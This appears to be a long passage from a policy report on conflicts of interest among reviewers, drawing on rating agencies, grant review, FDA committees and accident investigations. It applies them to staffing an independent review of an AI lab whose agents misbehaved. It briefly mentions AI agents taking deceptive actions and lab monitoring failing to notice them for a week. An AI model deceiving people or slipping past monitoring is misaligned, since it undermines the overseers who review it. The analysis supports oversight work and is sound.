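Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They originally sold these ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and its rival S&P did the same in 1974. For the four years in between, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P for ratings of the same bonds.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. This rise saved a typical issuer about $51,000 a year in interest,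 or $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

Because Moody's is the benchmark, a general improvement in the bond market can't explain the increase. The increase was also limited to bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if S&P was trying to please its new customers.

But higher ratings aren't necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studies the same change and reaches a more favourable conclusion. Once issuers were paying, they had a contract with the agency and more reason to share private information. The more optimistic ratings were followed by higher profits, and agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. By this account, S&P's ratings rose partly because it had learned more about the companies.

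Both explanations could be true, because being paid by the issuer could give the agency better information and also make it more generous. The choice between Petra and a stranger is similar, since closeness adds both knowledge and bias. The evidence on defaults is the most direct, because neither the agency nor the issuer would want to invent a default. Reviewers of AI incidents rarely see a later outcome that shows so clearly whether they were right.

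Duflo and colleagues cite two newer studies whose results are harder to explain by better information alone. One compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. The other study found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring complex debt products judged them more accurately than the team that handled the business side. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

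Raters can also be biased when someone other than the rated company pays them. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) offers preliminary evidence that raters who work for investors favour ratings that suit their clients' positions. It also suggests a remedy, since the bias was smaller when the rated company had sophisticated investors of its own to scrutinise the rating. A foundation that wanted AI labs to look reckless could similarly bias a review it paid for.

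### Reviewers who leave for the companies they judged

A reviewer who hopes to work for the company under review has a reason to judge it leniently, but also a reason to impress future employers with good work. Researchers disagree about which incentive matters more.

*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examined credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated, comparing their ratings with those of other agencies. The analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers, and those ratings became less informative about the companies' credit quality. The study found no sign that the same analysts inflated their ratings of other companies.

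That last result makes it unlikely that these analysts were simply generous or careless, but it doesn't prove that they were trading ratings for jobs. An analyst who sincerely admires a company might both rate it too highly and want to work there. Either explanation would give an appointing body reason to worry.

Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, linked analysts' careers to their ratings of securitised debt (loans bundled together and sold in shares). The investment banks that arranged these deals were more likely to hire analysts whose ratings had been accurate. This gives analysts who want a bank job a reason to be accurate, although the finding alone could also mean that banks hire talented people who would have been accurate anyway.

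DeHaan and colleagues (2015) found something similar among lawyers at the SEC who brought civil cases over misleading accounts. Those who later joined law firms that defended clients against the SEC had pursued their cases more aggressively. Defence firms want lawyers who know how to win, so being tough was a good way to get hired. But the researchers also found some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

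These results conflict less than they appear to. Cornaggia and colleagues measured how analysts treated the particular company that was about to hire them, while Kempf looked at how accurate analysts were across all their work. An analyst could build a reputation for accuracy over several years and then go easy on one company. The lawyers went to work for firms that represented defendants, rather than for the companies they had sued. The effect of a job prospect on a reviewer depends on whether the future employer benefits more from her skill or from her leniency.

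For Petra, this suggests treating a return to the reviewed lab differently from a career elsewhere in AI. A rule barring her from working for that lab for a year or two after the review would remove the incentive that Cornaggia and colleagues worry about. A ban on working for any AI company would also remove a reason to do the review well, and would probably deter most qualified candidates. In the US, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 sets a milder rule for rating agencies. If an analyst leaves for a company she helped to rate in the previous year, the agency must re-examine the rating for signs that a conflict influenced it.

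### Few reviewers and no agreed standard

The Gujarat experiment worked in a setting with advantages that AI incident reviews lack. Most importantly, there was a right answer to check the auditor's reading against. An engineer could measure the same chimney a few days later and compare the two readings, and the law set a limit for them. Financial auditors have nothing so precise, but an inspector can check whether they followed accounting standards.

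There is no comparable standard for how quickly a lab should notice that its agents are misbehaving, or for how much monitoring is enough. If Petra concludes that the lab's monitoring was reasonable, a back-checker can disagree with her but can't show that she reported a false reading. The lack of a standard would also make it hard to pay her for accuracy. A second team could still check parts of her work, such as whether she quoted transcripts correctly, or whether an independent reader of the same hundred transcripts would find the same number of deceptive actions. Her account of why the failure happened would remain mostly a matter of judgement.

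A standard could encourage false reports that just meet it. Gujarat's auditors made up readings just below the legal limit, and a rule that labs must detect misbehaviour within 24 hours might similarly lead to false reports of detection after 23 hours.

The auditors in Gujarat were also probably cheating on purpose. Checks and bonuses can make lying unprofitable, but they are less effective if a reviewer believes what she writes, as the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments seem to have done. Those agents' bias came from working for one side, so it might still help to have someone other than the lab appoint and pay reviewers. That is a reasonable inference from the experiments, but the Gujarat study provides no separate evidence for it.

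Random assignment also requires enough independent reviewers to choose from. The researchers in Gujarat had 42 audit firms to work with in the first year and 34 in the second, and more auditors volunteered than they needed. An appointing body that drew at random from four qualified AI groups would stop the lab from picking its favourite, but if all four needed the lab's models for their other research, any reviewer it drew would depend on the lab. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor must spend a long time learning a client's books. For AI labs, that might mean assigning a reviewer before anything goes wrong, though this would also give her more time to make friends there.

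Audit firms that worked under both arrangements reported more honestly when someone other than the factory chose them, paid them and checked their work. This is the most encouraging result for a small field, because it meant Gujarat did not need to find new auditors without ties to industry. But an auditor there needed only a few days' access to a factory's pipes and chimneys, and the law guaranteed it. An AI reviewer may need the lab's cooperation for years, and a central pool of money can't provide access to a model that only the lab has.

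## How peer review and expert committees handle recusal

Agencies that fund science mainly handle conflicts of interest by recusing experts from individual decisions while keeping them on the committee for other decisions. An auditor with a serious tie to a client has to give up the client, but funding agencies can rarely be so strict, because the people best able to judge a research proposal are often the applicant's colleagues, former students and rivals.

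### Leaving the room

At NIH, committees of working scientists, called study sections, score grant applications. Before a meeting, reviewers check the applications for people and institutions they have ties to and report any ties to the scientific review officer, who decides what to do. Reviewers certify their conflicts before and after the meeting.

The most serious conflicts keep a reviewer off the committee, for example if she has a major role in one of the projects under review or would profit directly from its funding. With most other conflicts, called "out of the room" conflicts, the reviewer can't see, discuss or score the application, and she leaves while the others discuss it. She has this kind of conflict if she works at the applicant's institution, has recently interviewed for a job there, or wrote a letter supporting the application. Working in the same scientific area generally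 doesn't count as a conflict. The agency can also keep the reviewer on the committee and send the application to a different one, as an official explains in NIH's *Conflict of Interest in Peer Review*.

NSF, the US National Science Foundation, gives its reviewers a similar list. A panelist who comes across a conflict must stop work at once and contact the program officer in charge. At the meeting itself, the program officer makes sure that anyone with a conflict leaves the room, according to NSF's *Panel Review Briefing* (2025). The two agencies draw some of their lines in different places:

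| Tie to someone involved in the application | NIH grant review | NSF panel |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborator or co-author | Past 3 years | Past 4 years |
| Doctoral adviser or student | Past 10 years | No time limit |
| Former employer | No separate rule | Past year |
| Fees and honoraria | Over $10,000 in the past year | Any honorarium in the past year |
| People close to the reviewer | Close family | Family, household members and their employers |

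NSF also counts a close friendship as a conflict of interest if a reasonable person who knew about it would question the reviewer's impartiality. In older slides (2017), NSF applied the same test to strong professional rivalries.

Under NSF's rules, Petra's shares would disqualify her, and so would her flatmate's job at the lab. She would also have a conflict with anyone on her old team who had worked on a project with her in the past four years. Under NIH's rules, she would have to leave the room if she had worked with one of them in the past three years.

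A study section loses little when a reviewer sits out two applications, because it considers 40 to 80 at a meeting and the reviewer can still help with the rest. An incident review has only one subject, so a reviewer with ties to the lab could help only with the parts those ties don't affect.

NIH is stricter when it is choosing a contractor. A reviewer can't serve on the committee at all if she has collaborated in the past three years with a key person named in any of the bids. Bidders for a contract compete directly, so a reviewer who left the room while her collaborator's bid was discussed could still help him by marking down the others.

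Since August 3, 2026, NSF has barred reviewers from any panel that is considering a proposal from their institution, according to Academic Jobs' *NSF Tightens Conflict-of-Interest Rules for Grant-Review Panels*. Program officers may now have to set up several panels for the same research area. Researchers worry about the extra work at an agency that has lost about a third of its staff in 18 months, as Garisto reports in *NSF tightens conflict-of-interest rules for grant reviewers amid workforce shortages*. In December 2025, NSF reduced the minimum number of outside reviewers for most grants from three to two, and in some cases to one, according to McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*. The stricter conflict rule removes some biased reviewers, but with fewer reviewers per proposal, any remaining bias has more influence on the result.

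### Journals and machine-learning conferences

Journals depend more on reviewers' honesty. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks reviewers to tell the editor about any relationship that could bias them and to withdraw if necessary. Editors are supposed to do the same. Most of this happens in emails between two people, which readers never see.

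*Conflict of interest in the peer review process* examined one sample of 144 studies and another of 115 randomised trials, all from journals that publish their review reports. Only 2% of reviewers in the first sample and 4% in the second reported a conflict. Another 28% and 30% didn't say whether they had one. None of the editors named on the journals' websites reported whether they had conflicts. These figures don't show how often reviewers recuse themselves, because someone who turns down a paper over a conflict leaves no report to count. They do show that readers often can't distinguish a reviewer with no conflict from one who didn't mention it. The emergency-medicine trial in which reviewers saw authors' conflicts and barely changed their scores suggests that reporting more conflicts would not be enough.

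Large machine-learning conferences receive too many papers to check for conflicts by hand, so they use software. On OpenReview, a platform many of them use, reviewers keep profiles listing their employers, email addresses, advisers and publications. The software blocks any match between a reviewer and an author who have shared an employer or written a paper together, typically in the past three years. Reviewers then bid for the papers they want. The software combines these bids with the similarity between each paper and the reviewer's own work, and looks for the set of assignments with the best overall fit.

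Some authors have formed groups to exploit this system, though nobody knows how common such groups are. *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (Littman, 2021) describes groups whose members told each other the titles of their papers, although authors and reviewers were supposed to be anonymous to one another. They hid their connections, bid to review each other's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts, and gave them good reviews. Friends who have never shared an employer or published together don't appear in the records that the software checks.

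One defence against collusion is to make the assignments partly random. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for organisers to limit the chance that any one reviewer gets any one paper. In a test on data from a 2018 conference, a limit of 50% still allowed over 90% of the best possible fit between reviewers and papers. A colluder would then get a friend's paper at most half the time, however she bid. The fit suffers little because a big conference usually has several people who could review a paper almost equally well, but an appointing body that needs someone who understands a particular lab's monitoring system may find only one candidate.

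### Connected reviewers are biased and better informed

These rules are based on the assumption that a connected reviewer does more harm than good. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li tested that assumption on NIH grants and found that reviewers were both more biased about work in their own area and better at judging it.

The main difficulty is that both explanations predict unequal treatment. If reviewers fund more applicants whose work they know, they may be favouring their own field or recognising good research that others would miss. Li separated the two by asking how the effect of a connection changes with the quality of the application. Bias should help strong and weak applications alike. Expertise should help the strong ones and hurt the weak ones, because a reviewer who knows the area can tell them apart. In an example with invented numbers,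 the chance of funding might look like this:

| Reviewer | Weak application | Strong application |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the area | 20% | 30% |
| Knows the area, biased but no better informed | 25% | 35% |
| Knows the area, better informed but unbiased | 15% | 35% |
| Knows the area, biased and better informed | 20% | 40% |

Li estimated both effects at once with an equation whose main terms are

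D = a + bQ + cR + dRQ

D is the funding decision, Q is the quality of the application, and R records whether a reviewer is connected to the applicant. The coefficient c measures bias, since it shifts the chance of funding at every level of quality. The coefficient d measures expertise, since it shows how much more closely decisions follow quality when there is a connection. Li also adjusted for how selective the funding was, because expertise could otherwise be mistaken for favouritism. When funding is selective, an application needs strong evidence to succeed, and a reviewer who knows the work can supply it with more confidence.

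Li's 2013 draft of the paper, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, uses data on 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005 for the R01, NIH's main research grant, worth $1.7 million on average. A reviewer counted as connected to an applicant if she had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

Quality was harder to measure, because a rejected project might never produce anything to judge. But applicants for these grants often submit nearly finished work and publish it whether or not they win. Li therefore matched each application's title to papers the applicant published on the same subject within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have funded them. Li then measured quality by how many citations those papers received.

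Connected applicants might also be better scientists, since good work gets cited. To account for this, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve on a study section for four years and have more influence than temporary members. The comparison works if permanent members don't tend to cite better applicants than temporary members do.

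Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality. But the correlation between decisions and quality was also over 50% higher when the applicant worked in a permanent member's area. Treating these applicants as strangers would have removed both the bias and the expertise, and made the funded research 2 to 3% worse, measured by later publications and citations. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives a loss of about 3% for the published version.

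That is a small advantage, and the published paper describes the benefits of expertise as only "weakly" greater than the harm from bias. The result also concerns citing someone's paper, which is a much weaker tie than living with her, and NIH doesn't treat working in the same area as a conflict. Li's result is a good reason not to exclude Petra for having worked on monitoring AI agents, but it is a much weaker guide to whether she should judge her former colleagues.

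Citations may also hide some of the bias. Well-known scientists attract citations partly because they are well known, so a committee that favoured them would appear to have chosen well. Li acknowledges that this would make the estimate of bias too low. The American Economic Association's article adds that people from outside the established networks may decide not to enter the field, a harm the 3% does not include.

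The direction of the bias isn't settled either. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, a 2016 paper on the same question, cites an experiment with blinded reviews in which reviewers judged proposals closer to their own work more harshly, perhaps because they saw more of the flaws. Li's reviewers could also have judged individual weaknesses more harshly and still have wanted their own field to get more money.

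### Strong and weak ties

A study of Spanish universities comes closer to Petra's situation because it includes personal ties. Between 2002 and 2006, candidates for associate and full professor in Spain had to pass a national exam, and a lottery decided which eligible professors sat on each jury. Two candidates might each have a former adviser in the pool, but only one might get that adviser as a judge. Because chance decided which one, researchers could attribute a difference in their success to the connection.

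Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, found that having a co-author or doctoral adviser on the jury helped a candidate as much as an additional standard deviation of research output. A jury member with a weaker tie, such as having sat on the candidate's thesis committee, helped about a quarter as much.

The study used successful candidates' later achievements to test whether juries were using inside knowledge or doing favours. If a judge knew about talent that didn't yet show in a candidate's record, it should have shown later. It did not when the judge was the candidate's adviser, co-author or colleague, and for these strong ties bias outweighed any gain in information. In the 2012 draft of the study, however, candidates promoted with the help of a weak tie were more productive in later years than other successful candidates.

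Later productivity is an imperfect test, since a jury might reasonably value teaching or loyalty to a department. *Promotion through Connections* (Bramoullé and Huremović, 2017) avoids this test by reanalysing the Spanish data using only what was known at the time of the exam. A jury that knows a candidate personally relies partly on things that don't appear in his record, so its decisions should look more random to an outsider who sees only the record. Favours make promotion more likely without adding this apparent randomness.

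Suppose the bar for promotion is one point above a modest candidate's record and one point below a strong candidate's, and that the jury adds a private impression with a standard deviation of 1. A favour is worth half a point, while inside information raises the standard deviation of the private impression to 1.5. The chances of promotion would be:

| What the connection brings | Modest record | Strong record |
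|---|---|---|
| No connection | 16% | 84% |
| Favours only | 31% | 93% |
| Information only | 25% | 75% |

Favours help both candidates, while information helps the one whose record understates his ability and, on average, hurts the one whose record looks strong, because the jury sometimes knows something bad about him. Bramoullé and Huremović found signs of both favours and information in the Spanish data, and they report that their results fit the evidence on productivity five years later. Their method assumes that a connection doesn't make decisions more random for some other reason, such as juries doing large favours for some friends and none for others.

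The Spanish and American results are reasonably consistent. Together they seem to suggest that knowing someone's field, or knowing the person slightly, helps a reviewer at least about as much as it biases her, while a close working relationship does more harm than good. An appointing body that wants expertise like Petra's might look for someone who has run monitoring at a different lab and has met Petra's old team only at conferences. That person could ask the lab for details she didn't know, such as where it keeps its logs.

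### The FDA's advisers

Medicine has struggled for decades to find experts with no ties to the company concerned. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside specialists whether it should approve new drugs, though it doesn't have to follow their votes. The specialists who know most about a disease have often run trials for drug companies or advised them, so the FDA has relied on waivers, which let someone take part despite a conflict of interest.

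The Code of Federal Regulations similarly lets the NIH director waive a conflict of interest if there is no other practical way to get expert advice and the conflict isn't substantial enough to be likely to affect that advice. Both conditions can be hard to meet in a small field, where an irreplaceable expert may also have the closest ties.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of committee members were recused. Of the disclosed conflicts, 19% of consulting arrangements were worth over $10,000, and 23% of research contracts and grants were worth over $100,000. The study found a weak relationship between some types of conflict and how people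 voted. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but it would not have changed the majority position at any of them.

The conflicts could have done harm despite the last result, because the researchers could remove a conflicted member's vote but not the effect of what she had said to the others before they voted. If she had persuaded two colleagues with no ties of their own, their votes would still have counted.

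Congress tightened the rules in 2007. It told the FDA to grant waivers only when a committee needed the person's essential expertise, and to cut the rate of waivers by 5% of its 2007 level each year until it was 25% lower. The FDA also had to publish each waiver before the meeting. In guidance the following year, the agency said it would generally exclude anyone with more than $50,000 at stake in the companies affected, even if it needed their expertise. Congress removed the cap on waivers in 2012, after complaints that committees were struggling to fill seats. In 2025, the FDA announced that, where the law allowed, it would restrict employees of the companies it regulates from serving on committees. Those employees had served as nonvoting industry representatives.

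The rules are mostly based on the monetary value of a person's ties, but the pattern of those ties may matter as much. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, analysed 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. The table compares the odds that members with ties voted for the company whose drug was under discussion with the odds for members without ties. The last column shows what these odds would mean if members without ties voted for the company 60% of the time, a figure invented for illustration.

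| Member's ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Votes for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 60% |
| The company and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Only the company | 1.49 | 0.03 | 69% |
| Only the company, as a member of its advisory board | 4.97 | 0.005 | 88% |

Members with ties to one company favoured it, while those who also had ties to its competitors did not clearly do so. An expert who works for several competing companies has less to lose if one is displeased, and the others may gain from a rejection. She may also differ in other ways, perhaps being so eminent that every company wants her advice. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is weaker than it first appears. The estimates, 1.49 for members with ties to one company and 1.16 for those with several, aren't far apart, and the fact that the second could be due to chance doesn't prove that those members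 were unbiased. The figure for members who sat on a company's advisory board is more striking, though it must come from a much smaller group. Companies may also choose board members who already like their drugs.

On this evidence, Petra would be a riskier choice than someone who had worked at three competing labs, because all her ties are to the lab under review. But competing interests cancel out only on questions where one company's loss is another's gain. A drug's rejection usually helps the maker of a rival drug. A report recommending that every lab spend far more on monitoring would cost all three competing labs money, so the other reviewer's ties could all bias him in the same direction.

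### What recusal can't reach

Recusal depends on a reviewer recognising a tie and on somebody being willing to enforce the rule. Friendships and grudges rarely appear on record, and some ties form only after the review. Piller (2018), in *Hidden conflicts?*, an investigation for the journal *Science*, examined payments that 107 doctors received after serving on FDA committees. Forty of the doctors received more than $10,000 in income or research support from the makers of drugs their committees had backed, or from competitors, and 26 of those 40 received more than $100,000. A form completed before the meeting could not have listed that money. The payments don't prove that anyone sold their vote, since companies also want to work with leading specialists, but a doctor who had seen colleagues receive such offers might well have hoped for one.

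A reviewer with a known conflict of interest can leave the room for one application and still affect the outcome by scoring competing applications. In 2017, NIH was choosing which research centres to fund for myalgic encephalomyelitis (ME), a chronic illness that few scientists study. Spotila, writing for the patient group MEAction, asked what would stop a reviewer from marking down her competitors' applications. A senior NIH official replied that staff and committee chairs knew how to spot a reviewer whose scores differed from the others', and that the group would then discuss the reasons. NIH doesn't publish its decisions about conflicts, so patients couldn't find out which experts had been recused from which applications.

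Much of the influence on a decision also comes before the meeting. Li describes how up to three members of a study section read and score each application in advance. The committee uses those scores to reject between a third and a half of the applications without discussion. Applicants usually know who the permanent members are and can suggest which committee should review their work, and they usually get their first choice. The FDA has committee members vote at the same time to keep them from following the votes of more senior colleagues, but by then they have spent the day listening to those colleagues.

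An incident review has even more of these early decisions. Petra might leave the monitoring section to a teammate and say nothing while he writes it. But if she had already helped choose which logs the team requested, or told him what a normal alert looks like, her view of the system would still influence his section. To work, recusal would have to start before the team requests any evidence, and someone else would have to explain the system to her teammate.

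Recusal is least useful against beliefs that a whole field shares. Li quotes a guide to NIH reviewing in which a reviewer admits that, if he thinks the most interesting work is in his own speciality, he will find other applications dull. Recusing him helps only if his replacement thinks differently. In the error formula for panels, such a belief is part of the shared bias, which stays the same however many members the panel has. NIH's method of looking for outlying scores would make matters worse, because it would single out only the person who disagreed with the common view. If everyone who builds monitoring systems for AI agents thinks it is reasonable for a failure to go unnoticed for a week, a panel of them will say so unanimously, and none of them will have a conflict to declare. An engineer from banking or aviation, where people expect alarms to work within minutes, would at least ask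 why it took a week.

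## How accident investigators use people from the organisation at fault

Air accident investigators in the United States usually put engineers from the airline and the aircraft's manufacturer on the investigating team. They leave these engineers out of the final judgement. The engineers have a worse conflict of interest than Petra, because they still work for a company that may face lawsuits over the crash. The two US inquiries into lost space shuttles also relied on insiders, but separated them less strictly from the people who reached the conclusions.

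### The party system

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has about 400 employees. Each year it investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents and another 500 on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. It can't employ a specialist in every aircraft, so it names outside organisations as "parties" to an investigation.

The NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, a form that party members sign, comes with guidance on who may join an investigation. An organisation qualifies if its employees, activities or products were involved in the accident and it can provide technical experts the investigators need. Airlines, manufacturers, suppliers, maintenance companies and pilots' unions have taken part. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, is automatically a party to aviation investigations. The NTSB's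 investigator-in-charge decides who else may join and can remove any party that ignores instructions or harms the investigation.

The investigator-in-charge divides the work among groups, each led by an NTSB investigator and responsible for one aspect of the accident. Party engineers help collect and document the evidence. They must tell the group's leader what they find before they tell their own company's coordinator. When the work at the site ends, the group completes field notes that every member must sign. A member who still disagrees signs anyway and writes her objection on the notes. The leader then writes a factual report, which the members can comment on but can't veto.

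A manufacturer's engineer may have to explain a faulty valve in front of an engineer from the airline, who has a strong incentive to notice if she leaves something out. Defenders of the system told Salon (1999) that the findings end up balanced because everyone has a conflict of interest. Krishna and Morgan make a similar case for consulting experts with opposed biases. A company attacked by an AI lab's agents could play the airline's role, but there may be nobody to play it if the agents misbehave only inside the lab.

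Some of what the parties contribute would be hard to get elsewhere. *Remarks by Jim Hall, Chairman*, a speech Hall gave while he led the NTSB, describes how the pilots' union helped investigate the 1994 crash of an ATR-72 airliner in Roselawn, Indiana. The union supplied engineering expertise and documents that identified an icing problem with the aircraft, and it supported icing tests that led to design changes. Hall was speaking to the union and may have been generous, but pilots who flew the aircraft were well placed to know how it behaved in ice.

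### Keeping lawyers out, and parties out of the analysis

Party representatives may not hold legal positions or represent insurers or people claiming damages. A lawyer defending a manufacturer has to think about how the explanation for a cracked bolt would sound in court, whereas an engineer can focus on why it cracked. The ban covers only the investigating team, so a witness may still bring a lawyer to an interview. Representatives also certify that they are taking part to help the safety investigation, not to prepare for a lawsuit, and promise that their employer won't later claim legal privilege over information they received by taking part.

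Parties take part directly only in fact-finding. The NTSB's staff analyse the evidence themselves, though any party may submit its own proposed findings and safety recommendations. The party sends copies to the other parties, and the NTSB adds the submission to the investigation's public record. The Board's members then discuss the final report at a public meeting, where parties can't interact with them. A manufacturer can therefore argue that the pilots were to blame, but the pilots' union can read its argument.

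Hall (1998), in *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman*, defended this separation against a national aviation commission's proposal that parties contribute to the analysis. The commission argued that "everyone's confidence would go up". Hall replied that the parties' confidence would rise, but that anyone left out would probably become more suspicious. By then, victims' families and their lawyers were also following investigations, and some already worried that parties could influence an investigation's direction or timing.

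Hall's argument is mainly about independence in appearance. The experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest a reason based on independence in fact. Even an honest engineer could favour her own side when deciding which of several causes mattered most, but she has much less room for bias when recording the position of a switch.

The separation doesn't stop parties from lobbying the people who make the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2007) cites a former NTSB chairman, Ellen Engleman Conners, who reported intense pressure on Board members from both American Airlines and the manufacturer, Airbus, after the crash of American Airlines flight 587. With two members dissenting, the Board changed the order of causes that its staff had recommended, giving more weight to the design of the rudder controls and less to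 the airline's pilot training. The public had no way to be sure whether lobbying had influenced the vote. It may not have, because the change matched the new recommendations in the report, and Conners maintained that lobbying had delayed investigations without changing their outcome.

### Legal powers and the international rule

Companies cooperate partly because the NTSB can compel them to. Under the April 2010 version of its rules, which accompanies the NTSB form, investigators can enter any property where an accident happened or wreckage lies. They can inspect and copy relevant records, question anyone who knows about the accident, and issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce. The NTSB alone decides how to test a part, who carries out the test and who watches.

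A company can mark documents as trade secrets and comment on any plan to publish them, but the NTSB decides whether to publish and normally has to give at least ten days' notice. OpenAI's reviewers, by contrast, worked under terms that let the company redact. The current US rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, also let the NTSB share one party's confidential information with the other parties, while protecting it as far as possible. An AI lab might object to this sharing more than to an outside reviewer, since the other parties could include its competitors.

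International investigations also combine an independent authority with help from insiders. Annex 13 makes the country where an aircraft crashes responsible for investigating, according to the AAIB, the UK's air accident investigator. IATA and IFALPA say the investigating authority must be independent of the national aviation authority and of anyone else who could interfere. *Introduction to Accident Investigation* quotes Annex 13 as giving it "unrestricted authority" over how it conducts the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated and designed can send representatives with technical advisers, who may come from the manufacturer. These countries can also comment on a draft of the final report, so they are more involved in the analysis than parties to an NTSB investigation.

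An investigation authority that is independent of the aviation industry may still depend on its government, which could be under suspicion. ICAO is updating Annex 13 to deal with such conflicts of interest, according to ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest*. The change follows accidents linked to suspected unlawful interference, which raised doubts about whether investigators could work independently or complete their investigations.

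### The missing Boeing study and RAND's criticism

A subpoena is of little use if investigators don't know that a document exists. When TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747, crashed off Long Island in 1996, fuel vapour in the centre tank was a suspected cause. Boeing had produced a study of heating in that tank in March 1980, but the NTSB did not receive it until June 1999, according to *Transportation Safety* (1999), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. A company of Boeing's size could lose track of a 16-year-old study without meaning to hide it, but the investigators still went without it for almost three years. Critics of the party system told Salon that the NTSB did too little to make companies disclose information that could implicate them.

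Hall had already asked the research organisation RAND to review the system in 1998. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the system worked well under most circumstances, despite conflicts of interest that could damage an investigation's integrity or appear to. It also found that poor training, equipment and facilities seriously threatened the NTSB's ability to lead investigations. An investigator who knows less than a party's engineers has trouble noticing what they leave out. Flight International reported that RAND called the NTSB "insular" for failing to use experts from universities and other parts of government.

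To address the conflicts of interest, RAND mainly recommended bringing in more experts with no stake in the outcome. It wanted academics and private consultants to be integral to the party process, alongside the companies, and suggested first surveying laboratories and universities across the country that could help. The Board followed some of this advice. It signed agreements with NASA, worked closely with several defence laboratories and regularly consulted academics. It also built a training academy, which opened in 2003, according to GAO.

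But the Congressional Research Service found in 2007 that the outside experts still mostly played a supporting role. The version of the NTSB's guidance for parties issued with the 2010 rules kept outside consultants off the investigative groups in all but "extremely rare circumstances". After a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in 2024, Featherston and Sterman's *Fly By* again questioned the agency's reliance on outside help.

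### Two space shuttle inquiries

President Reagan set up the Rogers Commission, formally the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, by executive order on February 3, 1986, six days after Challenger broke apart. Some of its members had close ties to NASA, the agency under investigation. The vice-chairman, Neil Armstrong, was a former NASA astronaut, and Sally Ride, another member, was still one. The commission's report lists some staff from NASA, and its appendices include reports by NASA's own teams alongside one from an independent test team.

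The physicist Richard Feynman, another member, suspected his colleagues wanted to protect NASA's reputation, according to CBS News. He wrote a separate account of how the agency judged risk. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* describes how the chairman, William Rogers, tried to persuade him to soften it, and how Feynman threatened to resign if the commission left it out. The commission published the account as Appendix F.

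*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman's appendix to the Challenger report, compared insiders' estimates of the chance of losing the shuttle and its crew on a given flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, so the engineers were much closer. An inquiry that interviewed only managers would have heard a much lower estimate of the risk. Someone reviewing a safety failure at an AI lab has the same reason to interview the engineers who read the alerts as well as the managers who report on them.

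Within hours of the shuttle Columbia breaking apart on February 1, 2003, NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, appointed every original member of the investigating board, according to BG Falcon Media's *NASA grants more independence to board investigating Columbia*. NASA had also written the board's charter. The text, reproduced in SpaceRef's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) Charter* (2003), assigned the agency's own Office of Space Flight to support the board. NASA's chief engineer served as executive secretary, and a NASA astronaut was an ex-officio member.

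Sixteen members of the House Science Committee asked President Bush to have the charter rewritten. In their letter, published in SpaceRef's *Science Democrats Seek Comprehensive and Clearly Independent Accident Review Board*, they warned that NASA appeared to control the board. They wanted the board to report to the president and Congress, with staff from other agencies. O'Keefe answered that only one NASA employee sat on the board, and told a congressional hearing, "We are not investigating ourselves."

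NASA amended the charter several times that month. It removed references to its own oversight and the deadline for finishing, and provided for public release of the report, according to *NASA adjusts independent panel after Congressional criticism* (2003). Fox News' *Rules governing Columbia investigative board changed to reflect independence from NASA* reported that the new wording gave the board final authority over the NASA employees helping it and let it use outsiders. After the hearing, NASA also removed any requirement for the board's chairman, retired admiral Harold Gehman, to coordinate with the agency or await its approval.

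Gehman told reporters that outsiders were gradually replacing the board's NASA staff, according to VOA. He also added Sheila Widnall of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to the board, which had 13 members by the time it finished. Its report included chapters on decision-making at NASA, the organisational causes of the accident and the parallels with Challenger.

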